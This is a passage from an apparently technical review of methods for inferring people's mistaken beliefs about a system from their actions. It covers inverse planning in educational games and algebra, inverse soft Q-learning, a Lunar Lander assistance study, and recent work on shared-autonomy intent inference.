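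Adding the missing entry, "can't buy", helps, but the observer has to think of it first. If it starts with a probability of 0.1 and the other three beliefs with 0.3 each, its probability rises to 0.30 after one attempt without a purchase and 0.96 after 17. Someone who merely thinks mitochondria are useless would occasionally buy one by mistake, so they would be unlikely to go 17 attempts without buying any.

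Something like this probably happened in LaMar's data. Of the 238 students, 50 never bought a single part. Their median number of attempts was 17.5, so they hadn't given up early. LaMar thought some of them might not have understood that the parts were useful, but found it odd that so many would miss the simplest point in the game, and suggested that some hadn't understood how to buy parts. LaMar's analysis couldn't account for that explanation, so 46 of these 50 students were among the 71 with the lowest ability estimates. Of the 12 students who did poorly in the game but reasonably well on the test, eight had never bought anything, which suggests that they had trouble with the game rather than with biology.

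When LaMar estimated the students' rewards as well, the error shifted to their inferred preferences. On a scale where winning a level was worth 1, the estimated penalty for buying a part was 0.97. Excluding the 50 students who never bought anything reduced it to 0.20. Taken literally, the first figure means that students disliked buying parts almost as much as they liked winning. Calibration tasks are meant to prevent this confusion between wants and beliefs, which recurred here because the analysis left out one possible belief.

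Extreme behaviour can also fall outside the model. One student built a microbe with 50 mitochondria and 157 chloroplasts, but LaMar's model allowed at most ten of each. LaMar removed the 710 actions, by 28 students, that exceeded this limit, so the analysis could not use those actions to infer what the students believed.

A very low β means that the person's choices look almost random under every belief on the list. Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, suggest that this may indicate a student whom the model doesn't fit. But the student who can't find the purchase screen would not have a low β, because their play fits "needs none" very well. A low β can also mean that the student plans badly.

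### Where the list comes from

Rafferty and Griffiths extended the method to algebra, where students can transform an equation in any way they like. They described each student by six numbers. Four concern particular mistakes, such as moving a term to the other side without changing its sign, which turns 2x + 3 = 6 into 2x = 6 + 3. The other two are the rate of arithmetic errors and β. Most of these numbers can vary continuously, so Reddy and colleagues are not quite right that this line of work can only choose among a discrete set of models, although the kinds of mistake are still fixed in advance.

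With simulated students, the median error in five of the six numbers was below 0.1. With real people, the model could interpret over 98 per cent of the steps they wrote. The list therefore covers most of what people do, but individual diagnoses could still be wrong. A student who turns 2x + 3 = 6 into 2x = 9 may have forgotten to change the sign or may have subtracted badly, and only a pattern over several problems can distinguish the two. In *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2020) later found that the model's assessments were consistent with those of experienced teachers.

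School mathematics suits this approach because researchers have studied its errors for decades. The mistakes on the algebra list came from work published in 1984 and 1990. In *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths cite earlier research in which a limited number of wrong rules accounted for many of the errors students make with fractions. Even so, Rafferty and colleagues call building the model of possible misunderstandings "the bottleneck" in applying the method to a new subject. Someone observing people use an unfamiliar machine usually has no such research to draw on, but can instead describe the dynamics with adjustable physical quantities, as Reddy and colleagues did.

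### Feedback based on the inferred beliefs

If the inferred beliefs are accurate, teaching based on them should help. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* shows that the method can give feedback while people are still playing, and Rafferty's dissertation reports that such feedback made learning more efficient.

An experiment on algebra had more mixed results. In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (2016), Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths analysed data from 164 adults who solved 24 equations, received a lesson in one skill, and then solved 24 more. Some participants received a lesson in the skill the model estimated to be their weakest, and the others received one in a randomly chosen skill. Participants improved from an average of 12.4 correct answers to 16.6, but the targeted lessons were not reliably better than the random ones.

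The diagnoses may have been right even though targeted and random lessons showed no overall difference. By the model's estimates, 35 per cent of participants had already mastered all five skills the lessons covered and 14 per cent had mastered none, so the choice of lesson may have mattered little for them. Among the remaining 51 per cent, targeted lessons raised scores by 5.3 problems and random lessons by 3.0. This comparison is fair in that the model rated these people's skills before they received either kind of lesson. But Rafferty and colleagues singled out this group after seeing the overall result. When they raised the threshold for mastery from 0.85 to 0.9, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.07).

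The result is therefore weak evidence that the model could tell people's stronger skills from their weaker ones. The experiment also can't separate the accuracy of the diagnoses from the quality of the lessons, as Rafferty and colleagues acknowledge. The scores would look the same whether only the diagnosis was wrong or only the video was unhelpful.

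## Fitting a mistaken model from actions: inverse soft Q-learning

Rafferty and colleagues had to list each kind of misconception in advance, and Golub and colleagues assumed that the dynamics were linear and that the monkey aimed straight at the target. Reddy and colleagues designed inverse soft Q-learning to avoid these restrictions. The observer can describe the dynamics with any model that has adjustable parameters, and the person's policy follows from planning under that model.

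### Why recorded movements are not enough

A person's mistaken model of a system can't be learned the way the system itself usually is, by training a model on recorded examples to predict the next state from the current state and action. When someone who thinks the cart's buttons are reversed presses left, the cart still goes left. A model trained on a thousand such presses would learn how the cart moves, but not what the person expected.

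The data don't include the state the person expected, so the observer has to infer it from the known goal and the button the person chose. Inverse soft Q-learning therefore uses the recorded states and actions and ignores which state followed each action.

### The objective and the constraint

For each calibration task i, the observer knows the reward function R_i and has a record of the person's actions. The unknowns are the internal dynamics T and a function Q_i for each task, which gives the long-run value the person expects from each action. Each task needs its own Q-function because a move that is good for reaching one target may be bad for reaching another, but all the tasks share one T because the person uses the same controls throughout.

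Reddy and colleagues look for the T and Q_i that

minimise − Σ log π_i(a | s), with the sum over all recorded actions in all tasks

subject to δ_i(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action

where π_i is the soft-optimal policy for Q_i, and δ_i is the soft Bellman error:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)], with the sum over all next states s′

The first line favors Q-functions that make the person's actions probable. T does not appear in that line, so without the constraint the Q-functions could reproduce the actions with any T. The constraint requires each Q_i to give the values that someone who believed T would calculate.

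In the cart example, the person has been told to go right but keeps pressing left. To make those presses probable, Q(left) must be higher than Q(right). The constraint then requires that pressing left lead somewhere more valuable than pressing right does. Because the observer has fixed the reward, the only way to satisfy the constraint is to change T so that pressing left moves the cart right.

With a single task, T could wrongly predict that every button leads straight to the target. Sharing T across tasks with different targets makes this harder, because the same button in the same place cannot lead to all of them.

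### Turning the constraint into a penalty

One way to satisfy the constraint exactly is to solve the soft Bellman equations again for every candidate T. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) did this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, and calculated how the solution changes with each parameter to improve the candidate step by step. The number of computations needed to solve for those changes directly grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. A grid of 49 squares with four moves has 196 pairs, which is manageable, but a moving point with two position and two velocity coordinates has 6.25 million states even if the observer divides each coordinate into only 50 steps.

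Reddy and colleagues instead adjust T and the Q-functions together, and add a penalty for violating the constraint:

cost = − Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The second sum covers all tasks, states and actions. The number ρ sets how heavily violations of the constraint are penalized. Penalty methods normally raise ρ in stages, so that the solution approaches one that satisfies the constraint. Reddy and colleagues kept ρ constant, at 2 in one simulation and 0.002 in another.

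A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper, in comments that the conference published, objected that this turns the constraint into a second objective, which the algorithm can trade against the first. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In a one-step task, suppose that a candidate T makes two buttons equally good, with Q-values of 0, so that someone who believed it would press left half the time. The person actually presses left 90 times out of 100. If T cannot change, minimising the cost gives these results:

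| ρ | Probability of pressing left under the fitted Q-values |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.51 |

When ρ is 2, the Q-values reproduce the person's behaviour almost perfectly, although nobody who believed T would behave that way. The penalty also matters less as the observer records more actions, because only the first sum grows.

This does little harm when T can change, since the remaining error pushes T toward a model that does explain the actions. It is a problem when no available T explains them, because under a weak penalty the Q-functions can still predict the actions well, and the observer may not notice that T is wrong. A strict constraint would expose the failure, since the fitted model would predict the actions badly. Where this is feasible, the observer can check for the problem by solving the soft Bellman equations afresh under the fitted T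 and seeing how well the resulting policy predicts the person's actions.

A small remaining error does not guarantee a good fit. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy, a small error in the equation can accompany a large error in the values, because errors on its two sides cancel. For example, if every value is too high by 1 and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01. That mistake is harmless under soft-optimal choice, since the person's choices depend only on differences between the actions' values. But errors that vary gradually from place to place also mostly cancel, and they can lead to a wrong inference about which next state the person was hoping for.

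Another reviewer called the penalty method simple but "rather inefficient and unstable", and would have preferred to derive the person's policy and the fitting objective from a single optimisation problem. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) describes another way to avoid repeated planning. It does the computationally demanding planning in advance, by training optimal agents for a whole range of internal models, and then finds the model whose agent best matches the observed behaviour. In a test on a simulated agent, the method recovered the agent's internal model.

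### Continuous states

When positions and velocities can take any value, the penalty covers infinitely many states, so Reddy and colleagues evaluate it only on a sample collected by letting a random policy control the real system. Averaging over next states would also require an integral, which they avoid by making the internal model deterministic, so that it predicts one next state for each state and action. They then minimise the objective by gradient descent, representing each Q-function with a small neural network.

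Sampling leaves some transitions out of the data. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if a relevant transition is missing, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the remaining data. For example, if the sample includes the step from state A to state B but nothing about what happens after B, A can have any value as long as the value of B is wrong by a matching amount. Here, the states most likely to have wrong values are those that the person expects to reach but random play rarely visits. The person's recorded actions and the smoothness of the neural network limit these errors, but neither guarantees correct values. One reviewer complained that it was unclear how to choose the random policy, even though the sample depends heavily on it.

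The deterministic model cannot represent some beliefs, such as that of the traveller beside the lava, who underestimated the chance of slipping. A reviewer pointed out that people seem to take uncertainty into account. Reddy and colleagues mention that one could instead estimate the average by sampling possible next states, which would allow for such beliefs but take more computation.

### The action-intent prior

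Even with several tasks, many different models may explain the same actions. Reddy and colleagues therefore also tried restricting T to mistakes about which action does what:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) × f(a_int | s, a), with the sum over all intended actions a_int

Here a is the action the person takes, and a_int is the action they would have taken if they had understood the system. The function f gives the probability of each intended action. If someone believes the cart's buttons are reversed, f(right | left) is close to 1, meaning that when they press left, they expect the effect that right really has. The observer fits f and calculates T from it.

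f has far fewer unknowns than an unrestricted T. In a grid of 49 squares with four moves, T has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free numbers, whereas f has 49 × 4 × 3 = 588. However, f can only describe a person who expects results that some available action could really produce.

Reddy and colleagues tested the restriction on two simulated users in such a grid. One had the same wrong idea of the four buttons everywhere. The other's wrong idea depended on their location, so they might expect a button to do one thing in the top half and another in the bottom half. The restriction made the fitted model more accurate for the first user, but its effect varied for the second. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to the second user's beliefs being further from reality. That can't be the whole explanation, because both users expected only moves that were really available, so the restriction didn't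 exclude either user's actual beliefs.

A reviewer asked whether f could be found more easily by working out the best action under the real dynamics, then counting which button the person presses when each action is best. This should work for these two users, because someone who has only relabelled the buttons can still go in every direction, so their best route is the same as everyone else's. It would not work for someone whose mistake changes the route itself. For example, a driver who thinks that a car stops instantly knows which pedal is the brake but presses it too late.

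### A user who ignores inertia

Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who makes a mistake of that kind while moving a point around a square with sides of length 1. The user has four arrow keys and must get within 0.02 of a target in at most 200 steps without leaving the square. Each key press changes the point's velocity by 0.01 per step, and the point keeps moving until another press slows it down. The user believes that each press moves the point by 0.01 and that the point then stops.

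Both the real dynamics and the user's version have the form x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, where x_t contains the point's position and velocity and u_t is the key press. For horizontal motion, this means:

new position = position + a₁₃ × velocity + b₁₁ × key

new velocity = a₃₃ × velocity + b₃₁ × key

Vertical motion has four corresponding numbers.

Suppose the point is at rest at 0.30 and the target is 0.32 to its right, at 0.62. The user expects to need about 32 presses. After the seventh press, the point is at 0.51 and moving at 0.07. After the eighth, it is at 0.58 and moving at 0.08. The user now expects to overshoot slightly and presses left, but the point moves to 0.66, past the target. Even if the user holds left from then on, the point does not stop until 0.94, which is 0.32 past the target. If the point had started at 0.40 with the target the same distance away, it would have left the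 square. Reddy and colleagues' simulated user sometimes swung back and forth around targets and sometimes went out of bounds.

A user who understood inertia would have begun to brake about halfway. Continuing to press right past halfway is a poor choice under the real dynamics but would be sensible if the point were about to stop anyway, and the fit uses this difference.

Reddy and colleagues gave the algorithm 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks. They set ρ to 2 and sampled the constraint from 500 runs of a random policy. Each Q-function was a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The algorithm recovered the user's model:

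| Numbers fitted | Meaning | Real value | User's value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₃, a₂₄ | Current velocity carries the point forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₃₃, a₄₄ | Velocity persists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁₁, b₂₂ | A key moves the point directly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b₃₁, b₄₂ | A key changes the velocity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This shows that the penalty and the sampled constraint can work in a continuous problem, despite the objections to them. The algorithm recovered the user's mistaken beliefs even though every movement in the data obeyed the real dynamics. It also did not change the first pair of numbers, which the user had right.

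The test was fairly easy in some respects. Reddy and colleagues allowed each number to vary only between 0 and 1, and every correct answer lay at one end of this range, so a fit that pushed each number in the right direction would eventually reach exactly the right value. A user who believed in half the real inertia would have been a harder test. The simulated user also chose actions in the way the algorithm assumes. There were only eight numbers to fit, although Reddy and colleagues also give seven as the most they used in a continuous task. They write that models with more parameters would need better ways of choosing among the candidates.

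The user was also unable to learn, whereas a real person would notice after a few of these 49,000 attempts that the point doesn't stop. A reviewer similarly asked why users of the grid would go on misunderstanding the buttons if they saw where each press took them. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, let a person's internal model change with each observation and fit the rule by which it changes. This would ordinarily require solving a new planning problem at every step. They avoid that by approximating the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the policy under any internal model. Their method can therefore follow a person who is discovering inertia, but only in problems that this approximation describes reasonably well.

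Reddy and colleagues based their user on an older finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging how objects will move. How far this applies to steering is uncertain. According to *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, people make surprising errors when they draw the path of an object that rolls off a cliff, but they seem to use different and sometimes more accurate knowledge for other physical predictions. Drawings may therefore be a poor guide to what people expect when they press a key, which is a reason to fit the model to their actions.

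### Internal-to-real transfer

Once an observer has fitted T, an assistant can use it without knowing the person's goal. It works out what the person expected their command to do and executes whichever action would really do that. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer:

executed action = the action a that minimises D_KL( T(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

Here a_user is the person's command. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. If a person thinks the cart's buttons are reversed and presses left, T predicts that the cart will move right. In the real system, pressing right best matches that prediction, so the assistant presses right.

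For the point with inertia, no key does what the user expects. Both models are deterministic here, so the divergence is infinite for every key. A natural substitute is to choose the key whose real result is closest to the expected one, which is equivalent to adding the same small amount of random noise to both predictions.

Suppose the user has pressed right once from rest. The point is still at 0.30 but is now moving right at 0.01. The user presses right again, expecting the point to move to 0.32 and stop. These are the real results of each key:

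| Key executed | Next position | Next velocity | Distance from the expected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.31 | 0.02 right | 0.022 |
| Up or down | 0.31 | 0.01 right and 0.01 up or down | 0.017 |
| Left | 0.31 | 0 | 0.010 |

The assistant therefore executes left, the opposite of the user's command, and the point stops at 0.31. On the earlier press, when the point was at rest, the results of all four keys were equally far from what the user expected. If the assistant keeps the user's key in such ties, the point moves 0.01 to the right for every two presses. That is half the speed the user expects, but the point goes where they steer it and doesn't overshoot. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the assisted user also tended to move directly to the target.

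Transfer looks only one step ahead and corrects only mistakes that appear in T. It can't help someone who expects the right result from each command but chooses a bad sequence of commands. It can also make things worse, because an assistant with the wrong T will override correct commands. Reddy and colleagues then tried transfer with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game.

### False belief or simplified planning

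Someone who overshoots a target may not believe in inertia, or may understand it perfectly but be unable to work out in time when to brake. The algorithm assumes that people plan nearly optimally under whatever they believe, so it will tend to attribute a false belief to them in the second case too. One reviewer asked whether users who knew the real dynamics might be unable to choose the right actions in real time, and another wanted a more principled way to combine mistaken models with imperfect planning. Reddy and colleagues partly agree, allowing that people who know the real dynamics may lack the mental resources to plan with them and may use a simplified model instead.

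There is good evidence that people simplify in this way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view. Afterwards, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues predicted the ratings by assuming that people choose which obstacles to include in their plan so as to maximise

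(result of following the plan in the real maze) − (number of obstacles included)

Participants were more aware of the obstacles that this formula included. In another experiment, with 78 people, the formula also predicted which obstacles people could locate from memory. Participants could see every obstacle and presumably knew they were all solid, but they seem to have planned as if some were not there.

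Inverse soft Q-learning fits a single model of how the system responds, T, to all the calibration tasks. A false belief about a control should carry over from one target to another, but a simplification depends on the target, because an obstacle that is irrelevant to one route may block another. If someone simplifies differently for each task, no single T describes them, and the fitted T will be a compromise between tasks. An observer could test for this by fitting T separately to different groups of tasks and checking whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.

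The simplified model may change while a person is planning. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data with a model in which people imagine moving along a route and consider an obstacle only when they are about to run into it. In two experiments where participants had to uncover hidden obstacles by moving a mouse over them, the new model's predictions of which obstacles they uncovered correlated with their behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier model. If this account is right, what a person leaves out depends partly on which route they happened to consider first, so they might use different models on two attempts at the same task.

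An observer can also fit the simplification directly. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward is known, as Reddy and colleagues do, but they estimate how strongly a driver tends to notice or ignore each kind of object. On one simulated road, the driver comes to two patches of ice, and slipping on the second could make them hit a parked car. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, because the danger there is great enough to get their attention. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives over both.

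Someone who falsely believed that ice isn't slippery would have no reason to avoid either patch. Raising the stakes can therefore help distinguish a false belief from moderate inattention, but not from strong inattention. The distinction matters if the observer wants to help by explaining how the system works, since an explanation is of little use to someone who already knows. An assistant that uses internal-to-real transfer needs only the model the person is acting on, as long as they keep using it.

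Banerjee and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated drivers. It recovered the tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car has such serious consequences that drivers usually take parked cars into account however strong their tendency to ignore them, so their behaviour gives little evidence of that tendency. The method has not yet been validated on human drivers, and it can only find tendencies that the observer has listed in advance.

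## Twelve people landing a simulated spacecraft

Real people may not choose actions the way inverse soft Q-learning assumes, so Reddy and colleagues also tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a small spacecraft. The players landed far more often when an assistant used the fitted model to reinterpret their commands, but whether the model describes what the players believed is less clear.

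### The game and the protocol

The player must land the spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. They can fire the left thruster, the right thruster or neither, and can switch the main engine on or off, giving six possible actions. The flags can be in any of nine places, and Reddy and colleagues treated each place as a separate task. The reward function for each task includes a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen, and terms that penalise speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site.

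Nine men and three women took part, with an average age of 24. They received the rules, practised for 9 to 18 episodes (landing attempts), and then played 45 with assistance and 45 without. The unassisted episodes served as the calibration tasks, with five demonstrations at each of the nine sites. The assistance was internal-to-real transfer, which executes the action whose real effect matches what the player expected their command to do. Reddy and colleagues varied which condition came first so that practice would not favour either.

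Some participants played with assistance first, before they had supplied any data for fitting a model. Reddy and colleagues therefore assisted each participant with a model fitted to the unassisted play of all earlier participants. After each participant finished, they fitted a second model to that person's unassisted play alone and checked that it was the same as the first. They do not explain what they did for the first participant, who had no predecessors.

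### Fitting the players' physics

Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, govern the physics of the game. Reddy and colleagues could run the game with any values of these numbers but had no formula for the result, so they could not adjust the numbers by gradient descent. Instead, they drew 100 random settings of all seven and fitted a weight φ_j to each setting j. The weights add up to one. The soft Bellman error from the previous section then becomes

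δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ φ_j × [R_i(s, a, s′_j) + γ V_i(s′_j)], with the sum over the 100 settings

where s′_j is the state that follows when the game runs with setting j. The fit gives more weight to settings under which the players' actions would have been sensible.

This makes the human study more like Rafferty and colleagues' work than Reddy and colleagues' general description of their method suggests. The observer again chooses from a list of candidates, although here the candidates were generated at random. The list is also sparse, since its 100 settings can't cover even the 128 combinations of "high" and "low" values for the seven numbers.

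Reddy and colleagues found that game speed affected the fit much more than the other six numbers did. They then searched over game speed alone and kept the others at their defaults. Game speed sets how much simulated time passes in each step, so in a slower game the forces are smaller and the lander generally moves more slowly. The players' actions were most probable under a game slower than the real one. Reddy and colleagues consider this plausible because the players often hit the ground, as if they underestimated gravity.

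But a slower game differs from the real one in more than gravity, and the final search did not consider alternatives, such as players overestimating the engine's power. Reddy and colleagues also set the penalty ρ to only 0.002, so weak that the Q-functions could reproduce the players' actions even if no available model explained them.

A slower game may also fit a player's actions better because people play imprecisely. Each action changes less in a shorter step, so the gaps between the actions' Q-values shrink and soft-optimal choice becomes more random. Suppose the best of the six actions is worth 2 more than each of the others at the real speed, and roughly 1 more at half speed. Under the formula, the player then chooses the best action 60 per cent of the time at the real speed and 35 per cent at half speed. A clumsy player who chose the best action 35 per cent of the time would fit the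 slower game better, even if they understood the physics perfectly. Rafferty and colleagues' β could have accounted for this clumsiness, but Reddy and colleagues' formula has no such parameter.

### Landings, crashes and ratings

Reddy and colleagues compared each player's results with and without assistance, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance. With assistance, success rates rose (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crash rates fell (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). With two conditions and 12 people, these figures imply that the average change was about three times the standard deviation of the players' changes, so someone who gained nothing from the assistance would have been a considerable outlier.

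With assistance, the lander's average speed was 30 per cent lower and it tipped over less. Switches between actions rose from 18 a minute to 84. Reddy and colleagues attribute the faster switching to the players. But if they counted the actions the game executed rather than the keys players pressed, the assistant did some of the switching.

Players also rated ten statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are six of them:

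| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < 0.001 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 | < 0.05 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < 0.01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > 0.05 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < 0.01 |

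The last two rows are the most interesting. Players felt that the game did what they intended only with assistance, when it sometimes did something other than what they commanded. Without assistance, it carried out every command. People who are winning may rate everything more highly, but that would not easily explain why one rating rose by 2.5 points and the other by only 0.67.

The players may have expected a slower lander, or they may have known what it would do but been unable to press the right key in time. The ratings fit both explanations equally well.

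### One model for all the players

Because each player's model matched the one from earlier players, the study found no individual differences in how people misunderstood the game. It could have missed small differences, since Reddy and colleagues chose from a limited set of candidate models and had only 45 episodes from each person. But an observer who wants to know whether and how a particular person is mistaken learns little from a model that is the same for everybody.

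The assistant's model came from other people's play, so its success cannot be due to overfitting the player it assisted. Given the agreement, a designer could also calibrate an interface on a few people and then use the result to help newcomers. Some players had already played 45 assisted episodes when they supplied their unassisted data, so the agreement suggests that playing with assistance did not much change how they flew without it.

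However, a mistake that everyone makes may be due more to the game than to its players. Any novice might fly a fast, unstable lander as if it were slower, regardless of what they believed about its physics.

### The same nine landing sites

The players flew to the same nine sites in the calibration and assisted episodes, so the study tested the fitted model on new people and new flights, but not on new goals.

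The experiment also did not test whether the model helps an observer infer a person's goal. Internal-to-real transfer does not use the goal, so the assistant never had to infer the player's intended landing site. Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards only from simulated users in a grid world. A reviewer of the paper suggested completing the argument by adding a Lunar Lander task with a slightly different objective, such as hovering.

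Hovering would have been a useful task because it might also show why people crash. A player who underestimates gravity should tend to sink, at least at first, while one who understands gravity but reacts late should bob up and down.

### Slow game or slow reactions

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a paper on a fast fighting game, puts human reaction time at over 200 milliseconds. Even a player who understands the lander perfectly will therefore act on what they saw at least a fifth of a second earlier.

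Suppose the lander is drifting sideways toward the flags at 1 unit per second, and a thruster can slow it by 1 unit per second every second. The player should start braking 0.5 units from the flags. They decide to brake at the right moment but press the key 0.2 seconds later, when the lander is only 0.3 units away, and they overshoot. The late press would have been right if the thruster were two thirds stronger. An observer who explains errors only by mistaken beliefs about the physics will conclude that the player believes something like this.

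Delay can cause the kind of flying that Reddy and colleagues saw. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes how a controller that acts on delayed feedback keeps pushing a hand after it has reached its target, then overcorrects in the other direction. *At Human Speed* (2018) added a delay between an artificial player's choice of action and its effect, and performance in the same fighting game fell drastically as the delay grew.

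The best evidence comes from an earlier study of the same game. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated pilot that landed successfully 72 per cent of the time and crashed 3 per cent of the time. They then made it repeat its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, which they compared to poor reaction time in a person. The game ran at 50 steps a second, so the pilot waited an average of only 0.13 seconds for each chance to choose a new action. Its success rate fell to 15 per cent and its crash rate rose to 75 per cent, even though it had no false belief about the physics.

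Reaction time and belief are partly linked, because people can compensate for a delay by predicting what will happen during it, as Golub and colleagues' monkeys apparently did. In *At Human Speed*, artificial players with a human-like delay could challenge world-class human players when given a model that predicted the game's state. People also learn to anticipate. In *Interacting Learning Processes during Skill Acquisition*, participants balancing a pole on a cart acted earlier and earlier relative to the pole's movement as they practised, and their timing was closely related to how well they balanced it. A novice lander pilot may therefore suffer more from delay because their predictions are poor, but this does not necessarily mean they believe the lander is slow.

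Reddy and colleagues mention reaction time as one reason people need assistance, but, unlike Golub and colleagues, they did not include it in the fit. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by pausing the game after every step until the player chose an action. If players still flew as if the lander were slow, reaction time could not be the reason.

The distinction affects how widely an observer can use the model. A delay does the most harm when the lander is moving fast and little when it is moving slowly, while a false belief about gravity should affect slow flight too. The fitted model may be good enough either way for helping people play this game at this speed.

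### Assistance without a model of the player's beliefs

The players' success only weakly supports the fitted model, because Reddy and colleagues compared assisted play only with unassisted play. Almost any competent help might have produced the same result.

Using a slower game for internal-to-real transfer can amount to a speed limit. In an invented example, gravity adds 1 to the lander's falling speed in each step, and firing the engine reduces that speed by 1 overall. The lander then falls by its new speed. The fitted game runs at half speed, so it halves both the changes in speed and the distance the lander falls. The lander is falling at 3, and the player leaves the engine off:

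| | New falling speed | Distance fallen | Difference from what the player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player expects, by the fitted model | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Real result with the engine off | 4 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Real result with the engine on | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The assistant fires the engine because that comes closest to the expected result. In this example, it fires whenever the lander is falling faster than 1.5, regardless of the player's command. A simple automatic brake would do the same without modeling the player's beliefs.

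The earlier study tested such help with a "copilot" that learned from rewards which actions tended to work. The copilot ruled out actions much worse than the best one, then executed whichever remaining action was closest to the player's command. It had no model of what players thought about the physics. Twelve people played 30 episodes with the copilot and 30 without. With the copilot, success rates rose (F(1,11) = 165.0), crash rates fell (F(1,11) = 260.0), and actions switched faster than when players flew alone. These improvements were at least as consistent across players as those in the later study, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Reddy and colleagues had made the lander's legs sturdier in the earlier one.

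The earlier study also included episodes in which the copilot flew alone. Every participant landed successfully more often with the copilot than the copilot did alone, so the players' commands clearly helped. The later study has no equivalent test. It would have been more informative to compare the fitted model with an arbitrary slow model, or with a brake that ignored the player's expectations.

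Later studies often use more comparisons. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) also had 12 participants. They controlled a robot in four ways: by hand, with a fixed half share of assistance, with assistance that depended only on how confident the robot was about their intent, and with the proposed method. The fixed half share helps show whether a method does better than a constant amount of help. But every participant began with manual control, as in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025), so practice could account for some of the improvement over manual control. Reddy and colleagues avoided that problem by varying the order of the conditions.

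### Intent inference in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on shared autonomy has mostly been about inferring what the operator wants, not what they think the controls do. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use a game controller to pick items out of a container with a robot arm. The robot had a list of six possible goals and updated the probability of each from the direction of the operator's commands and where they looked on the screen. The more certain the estimate, the more the robot steered toward the likely goal by itself.

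Genua and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when all six goals are equally likely and 0 when one goal is certain. If one goal has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.02 each, the scaled entropy is 0.27. The operator's commanded position then has a weight of 0.27, and the likely goals have a weight of 0.73. This method reduced the time to retrieve an object by at least 61 per cent and the operator's input by at least 60 per cent, compared with two other assistance methods.

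The method treats the direction of a command as evidence of where the operator wants to go. An operator who thought left and right were reversed would push away from the item they wanted, and the robot would count this as evidence against the correct goal. The operator would still look at that item, though, since people can look at what they want without understanding the controls. Gaze may therefore prevent some errors caused by mistaken beliefs without anyone having to estimate those beliefs.

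Other researchers use large pretrained models to infer goals from images and language. *Casper* (2025) infers what an operator intends using models that process both images and text. *Assistron* (2026) combines spoken instructions with joystick commands. *I See What You Want* (2026) infers the operator's overall task from what the robot's cameras have seen so far, then passes a description of the task to a robot that finishes it alone. The operator's mistaken ideas about the robot's movements no longer matter once the robot takes over, but they could matter earlier if clumsy control makes the robot appear to be doing a different task.

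*GUIDER* (2026) estimates how likely the operator is to want each possible grasp of an object, and keeps this estimate separate from the decision about how to help. Bowman and Zhang (2025), in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, treat sudden jumps in an operator's hand movements as signs of a new goal. They tested this on 600 recorded trajectories. Their dynamics model describes how the operator's hand moves, not how the operator expects the robot to respond.

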